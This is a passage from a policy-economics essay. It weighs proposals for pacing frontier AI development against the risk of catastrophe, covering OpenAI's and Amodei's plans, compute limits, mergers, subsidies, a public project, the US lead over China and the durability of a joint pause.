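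In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. For the first threshold, they would have to show that people can still monitor what the models do. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan relies on standards agreed between companies and gives governments no specific role. OpenAI is open to legislation, however. It published a blueprint for a federal framework in June, and Altman has said he would welcome one.

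| | Developers it binds | How a breach would come to light | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The five that signed | An outside auditor at each company | None specified |
| OpenAI's standards | Those that agree | Published measurements, with no named verifier | None specified |
| Amodei's proposed law | All frontier developers under US law | Audited risk reports, outside tests and embedded evaluators | The government can block training or deployment |

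Only Amodei's law meets all three conditions within the United States. The power to block a model also deters cheating better than a fine, because developers cheat to get ahead and a block takes away that lead.

The waiting period would have a moderate effect. Under Gan's equations, requiring research agents to be at least 90 days old would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to about 21.5. The second half of the climb in capability, where most of the danger lies, would take about 4.5 months instead of 2.9. A 15 percent ceiling on capability research would lengthen that half by less. The 90-day estimates probably overstate the effect of Amodei's rule, which covers only much more capable models and exempts safety work. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that the proposed waiting periods were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from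 accelerating dramatically.

OpenAI's essay explains why companies want a common standard. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September came at a "real competitive cost". But a common standard would not reduce this uncertainty unless someone verified that companies followed it.

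### Protecting incumbents, measuring the frontier and misusing the law

Ferguson's worry that the leading companies want to shut out competitors has support inside the industry. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for a cartel. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can also influence when its competitors pass it.

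How much pacing protects incumbents depends on the rule. A limit on everyone's rate of progress keeps the leaders ahead. A rule that applies only above a capability threshold restricts the leaders first and lets others catch up, as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. OpenAI's thresholds work this way, and the company says it wants an ecosystem in which many companies succeed. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a small company proportionally more, which is a reason to exempt developers far from the frontier.

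A threshold requires a measure. OpenAI proposes using perplexity, its preferred measure, alongside other evaluations, but perplexity is weak because it misses gains made after pretraining. It is also hard to compare between companies, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted, according to Diario TI. OpenAI computes its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Amodei nevertheless welcomed the idea as a step towards a common measure.

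Westover and Sheffield make a deeper criticism of Amodei's plan. They argue that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, and that companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for tests and risk reports, but less so for the waiting period, which requires a regulator to judge only whether a model is much more capable than the last one.

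Companies could also comply in form only. thezvi doubts that any specification for a risk report could stop a determined company from gaming it, and says that Anthropic already writes one safety framework for California's law and another that it really uses. A government could abuse its new powers too, by blocking a company it disliked or approving whatever a favoured one submitted. To avoid relying on a single authority, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even when they comply.

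The last objection is that Chinese developers would keep racing. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei proposes combining domestic regulation with export controls on chips, blocks on remote access to data centres, and better protection against the theft or copying of models. This would protect the US lead while American companies slowed down, but it would not make Chinese developers any safer. Chinese state media have attacked the plan, with China Daily calling it a club with rules drafted "before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware.

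### Congress in December

Legislation is closer than it was in the summer, but it is still not near passage. In September, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that several bills and drafts were circulating, some bipartisan, but that there was no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Democrats will control Congress next year, but Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

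The leading proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their own systems. Most of these would make dangerous behaviour easier to see or stop, but would not limit how fast companies develop new models. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Amodei opposes a pause as infeasible and undesirable. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, the parts of his programme closest to becoming law are three chip export bills, which lawmakers are trying to attach to a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026.

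Some critics doubt that Anthropic will fight for the rest. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says that the company's lobbyists have supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when it posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic publicly supports it.

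Lawmakers have not decided whether a federal law should override state laws. A weak federal law that did so could leave developers less constrained than they are now, because California, New York and Illinois already have AI safety laws.

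## Changing who competes and with how much compute

The laws before Congress would restrain existing developers. A government can also influence how many developers there are, how much compute they have and what they pay for it. Developers would still choose what share of their automated research labour goes to safety, but with different incentives.

### Fewer developers or less compute

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, limits on resources and a cautious public developer can each make society better off, but only in some environments. The earlier example of firms racing for AGI shows why. Suppose the industry has six units of research compute, where one unit is the amount each firm had in that example. The table divides them equally among the developers, and the last column halves each developer's compute.

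| Developers | Average time until AGI | Probability of catastrophe once AGI arrives | The same with half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.1 years | 27.4% | 26.6% |
| 3 | 6.7 years | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 7.3 years | 22.7% | 23.5% |
| 1 | 10.0 years | 16.7% | 19.4% |

Mergers lower the risk in every row, even though the industry's total number of chips stays the same. A developer with fewer rivals has a better chance of winning the prize, so it has more to lose by hurrying.

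A limit on compute lowers the risk only in a crowded race, where developers expect the race to end badly and gain from delaying the end. With one or two developers, it raises the risk. The limit still delays AGI, which may be worth a slightly higher risk if society uses the time well. But Dziuda told UChicago Harris that it may work better for a government to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can do both safety and capability research.

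Mergers can also go wrong in ways other than two followers combining to threaten the leader. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing companies may deploy AI later than they would if they maximised joint profits, because each waits to learn from its rivals' experiments. In that case, a merger would bring deployment forward. The paper also finds that premature deployment is more likely when companies use similar technology.

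### A public project that does not hurry

According to UChicago Harris, the economists see merit in a government project that puts safety before speed. It could reach AGI more safely and encourage private developers to be more careful.

In the example, a project with one unit of compute that gives 95 percent of it to safety would win only 3 percent of the time against six private developers with one unit each. The risk would fall from 27.4 to 26.7 percent. With ten units, more than its rivals have combined, the project would win 23 percent of the time and the risk would fall to 22.0 percent. Nearly all of this benefit comes from the project's own wins, because the private developers raise their safety shares by only about 0.2 percentage points.

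Private developers become more careful only if losing to the public project is better for them than the race they were already in. This is true of the six developers, whose race has a negative expected value, but not of a developer that had no rival. In that case, the project can raise the risk even if it is slightly more careful than the developer. For example, suppose a lone developer with one unit of compute gives 77.5 percent of it to safety. If a public project of the same size enters and gives 78 percent, the developer cuts its share to 76.3 percent, and the risk rises from 22.5 to 22.9 percent.

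A government might also lose patience. If politicians present the project as a way to beat China, the government has much the same reason to hurry as a company does.

### Whether the leader or the laggard should get cheap compute

Governments and cloud companies can also change the price of compute. Jensen and colleagues note that cloud providers regularly give some customers better terms, and cite OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft.

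Suppose first that everyone pays the same price, and that a price cut leads two identical developers to double their compute for both safety and performance. In their model, the odds of safety change by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*), where *θ* is again the strength of the trade-off between safety and performance. If *α* and *β* are 0.5 and *θ* is 2, odds of 9 fall to 6.4, and the chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 90 to 86 percent. If *θ* is 0.5 instead, the odds rise to 10.7 and the chance to 91 percent. Higher compute prices therefore improve safety only if danger grows quickly with performance.

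If a government can subsidise one developer, which one it chooses depends on how the subsidy would change the lead. Subsidising the leader widens the lead, which raises the leader's safety share and lowers the follower's in the illustrative formula for splitting a research budget. Subsidising the follower has the opposite effects.

Jensen and colleagues compare these effects for a leader that is twice as productive as its rival and a subsidy that halves the price of compute:

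- When *θ* is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety even if they are close, while a wider lead pushes the laggard to cut corners. The laggard should get the subsidy.
- When *θ* is high, a close race makes both neglect safety. The leader should get the subsidy, because a wider lead lets it spend more on safety.
- When *θ* is higher still, any subsidy of this size does harm, and it is best to give none.

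These results assume that any developer can cause a disaster. If only the winner can, a careless laggard matters less because it seldom wins, and subsidising the leader is better than subsidising the laggard whenever *θ* is above −1. Loss of control probably involves a high *θ*, so under the model it is better to subsidise either the leader or no one in crunch time.

A very large subsidy can make one developer's compute so cheap that its rivals can barely compete, which lets the developer make a disaster as unlikely as it wants. However, a moderate subsidy to one of two equal developers lowers safety unless *θ* is low. The result for very large subsidies also requires that the developer values performance only for winning. A real developer that wants better models sooner, for revenue or prestige, would spend some of the cheap compute on speed.

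Subsidising the developer that cares more about safety can also backfire. Jensen and colleagues find that, if only the winner can cause a disaster, the subsidy should go to the developer that thinks safety is harder to achieve, provided the two disagree strongly enough about this. If they disagree only mildly, subsidising its rival can be better. If the developers instead differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less worried one, since the more worried one gives up less safety under pressure anyway.

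### What a dominant developer would cost

In Gan's baseline, the first rival adds most of the risk, so mergers achieve most of their possible risk reduction only if they leave a single company. A common rule would lower the risk as much as a monopoly would while keeping all three companies in business, so the case for a monopoly is strong only if nobody can enforce such a rule.

The greatest danger of a monopoly is concentrated power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a warning that a company with a decisive advantage could use its economic dominance to gain political control and end up running "a world government dictatorship". It also argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, because safety is often part of a product's quality, but that they neglect research on catastrophic risks. A monopolist would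 have less reason to fix the ordinary failures that now send customers to a rival.

Customers would also have less choice and probably pay more. Employees who objected to the company's practices would have nowhere comparable to go, and a government that relied on the company's models would find it hard to block them. Amodei's method of spreading good practices through hiring also depends on having rival employers. None of the race models includes these losses.

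Having two strong developers might be a reasonable compromise. This would preserve some of these checks, but in Gan's model the developers would still run a 53 percent risk unless a rule limited their speed.

### Would Chinese developers take the lead?

Neither rules for American companies nor a merger of all of them would bind Chinese companies. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks has argued that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts".

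A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that slowing down would shrink the US lead less than this suggests. It estimates that Chinese models are about 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American work. The larger figure starts from an Institute for Progress estimate that leading US laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is thought to close about half of that gap.

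Chinese companies also save money by arriving later. They can use techniques that others have proved to work, and buy training data and practice environments for a fraction of the original price. If American developers slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy or buy cheaply. According to the analysis, limits on compute or on automated research would use up part of the US lead but probably not all of it. Holding back new models for longer would roughly preserve the lead, because Chinese companies would also have to wait for them. However, it would not slow research inside the American companies.

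A rough calculation supports the first conclusion. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over 3 months. Dean and Larsen's example developer would cut capability research from 66 to 15 percent of its compute, which is about two doublings, or 7 months. Its compute advantage would then be worth about 6 months. If copying still erased half of that advantage, the lead would shrink from 6.5 months to about 3, leaving little margin for error. This calculation is based on past progress and may not hold once AI does most of the research.

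The evidence on copying is thin, as the analysis acknowledges. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning does little to protect coding agents from copying, because customers still see which files the agents edit and which tests they run. Chinese companies seem to have copied most, and come closest to American ones, in coding, which is also the skill that automated AI research depends on most.

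Other estimates are similar. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives a gap of 3 to 6 months, which Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks could almost double without distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could reach 9 months now that the United States has restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies abroad and American developers have made distillation harder. Several of these figures rely on comparisons by Epoch AI, so they are not fully independent. The comparisons date models by their public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months first, so the ChinaTalk analysis estimates that the true lead is about two months longer.

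The gap can also close suddenly. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Aqib Zakaria said in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that it had shattered the illusion that the United States was pulling further ahead. Overtaking may be harder than catching up, though. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought copying could narrow the gap but would make it hard to get ahead.

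The cost of a safety rule also depends on what it requires. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that disclosure and testing rules add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold. This is a good answer to objections to those rules, but a ceiling on capability research would cost far more.

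Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, questions whether any lead would be enough. People in Washington said they wanted the United States to be further ahead before it slowed down, but none could say how far. Qian argues that the worry is partly psychological, so a longer lead may not settle it. One way to lengthen the lead is to speed up American AI, which is the opposite of pacing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing also makes an opponent more likely to race.

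### Domestic limits when a foreign rival keeps racing

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a foreign follower to his takeoff model. The follower starts six months behind and progresses through its own research and by copying, which closes about 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month. Copying accounts for 81 percent of its progress at first but slows as the gap narrows, so if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. The 12-month figure is the AI Futures Project's judgement. A follower that relied more on its own research would catch up faster, taking 7.6 months if copying supplied only 41 percent of its initial progress.

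The speed that is jointly best for the three domestic developers is now too slow. If the leader puts 0.06 percent of compute into capability research, it loses its lead after about 14 months. It needs to put in at least 0.85 percent to stay ahead until it finishes. The table shows the combined risk from both countries.

| Rule in the leading country | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
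| Monthly limit on risk | 97% |
| Research only with older models | 87% |
| Capability research at 2.5% of compute | 57% |
| Capability research at 5%, safety at 25% | 41% |
| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | 29% |

The limit on risk and the rule on older models resemble two of the AI Futures Project's proposals. The limit and the rule both make the leader's research safer, but they slow it mostly at the end of the takeoff period, when the follower can catch up and run its own, less careful programme at the most dangerous capabilities. Compute shares spread the delay over the whole period. The 12-month pause does best, but the follower has caught up by the end of it, so the leader has no time left to respond to a surprise.

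These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere when the first country finishes, for instance because it can then protect itself against the other's AI. If the follower's takeoff continues, the risk is 99 percent without rules and 94 percent with the 12-month pause. In that case, American restraint reduces the risk only slightly unless the follower's research becomes safer too.

Making it harder for the follower to copy lets the leader pause for longer. Halving the rate of copying would allow a pause of about 15 months and lower the risk from 29 to 18 percent. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a stand-in for chip controls, would lower it only to 24 percent. Gan does not count the cost of either measure.

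### How long a joint pause could last

If both countries paused, neither would fall behind the other. A 12-month joint pause gives a risk of 27 percent, only slightly lower than if the leader paused alone, but a joint pause can last longer. A 24-month joint pause gives a risk of 7 percent, provided the first country to finish ends the danger for both.

Each country could still gain by secretly continuing its research. In Gan's illustrative game, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it breaks the agreement undetected. If the other country finds out in time, it resumes its own research and the country that cheated gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 percent.

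That chance becomes harder to maintain because chips keep accumulating during the pause. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up, but one that cheats after two years needs only 5.7, although the visible gap has not changed. Inspectors therefore have to find breaches faster, which costs more. In the example, after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs each country more than it gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months. An agreement that also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research lasts 25.5 months, because cooperation is then worth more to both countries.

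Gan assumes the payoffs and monitoring costs, so these dates don't show how long a real treaty would last. He also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a serious loss in itself, even though in his calibration a leader overtaken that way would still finish first after restarting.

An agreement between more equal countries is harder to sustain. At the start of the pause, a follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. Neither country would then pay for enough monitoring to sustain the agreement unless monitoring cost about half as much.
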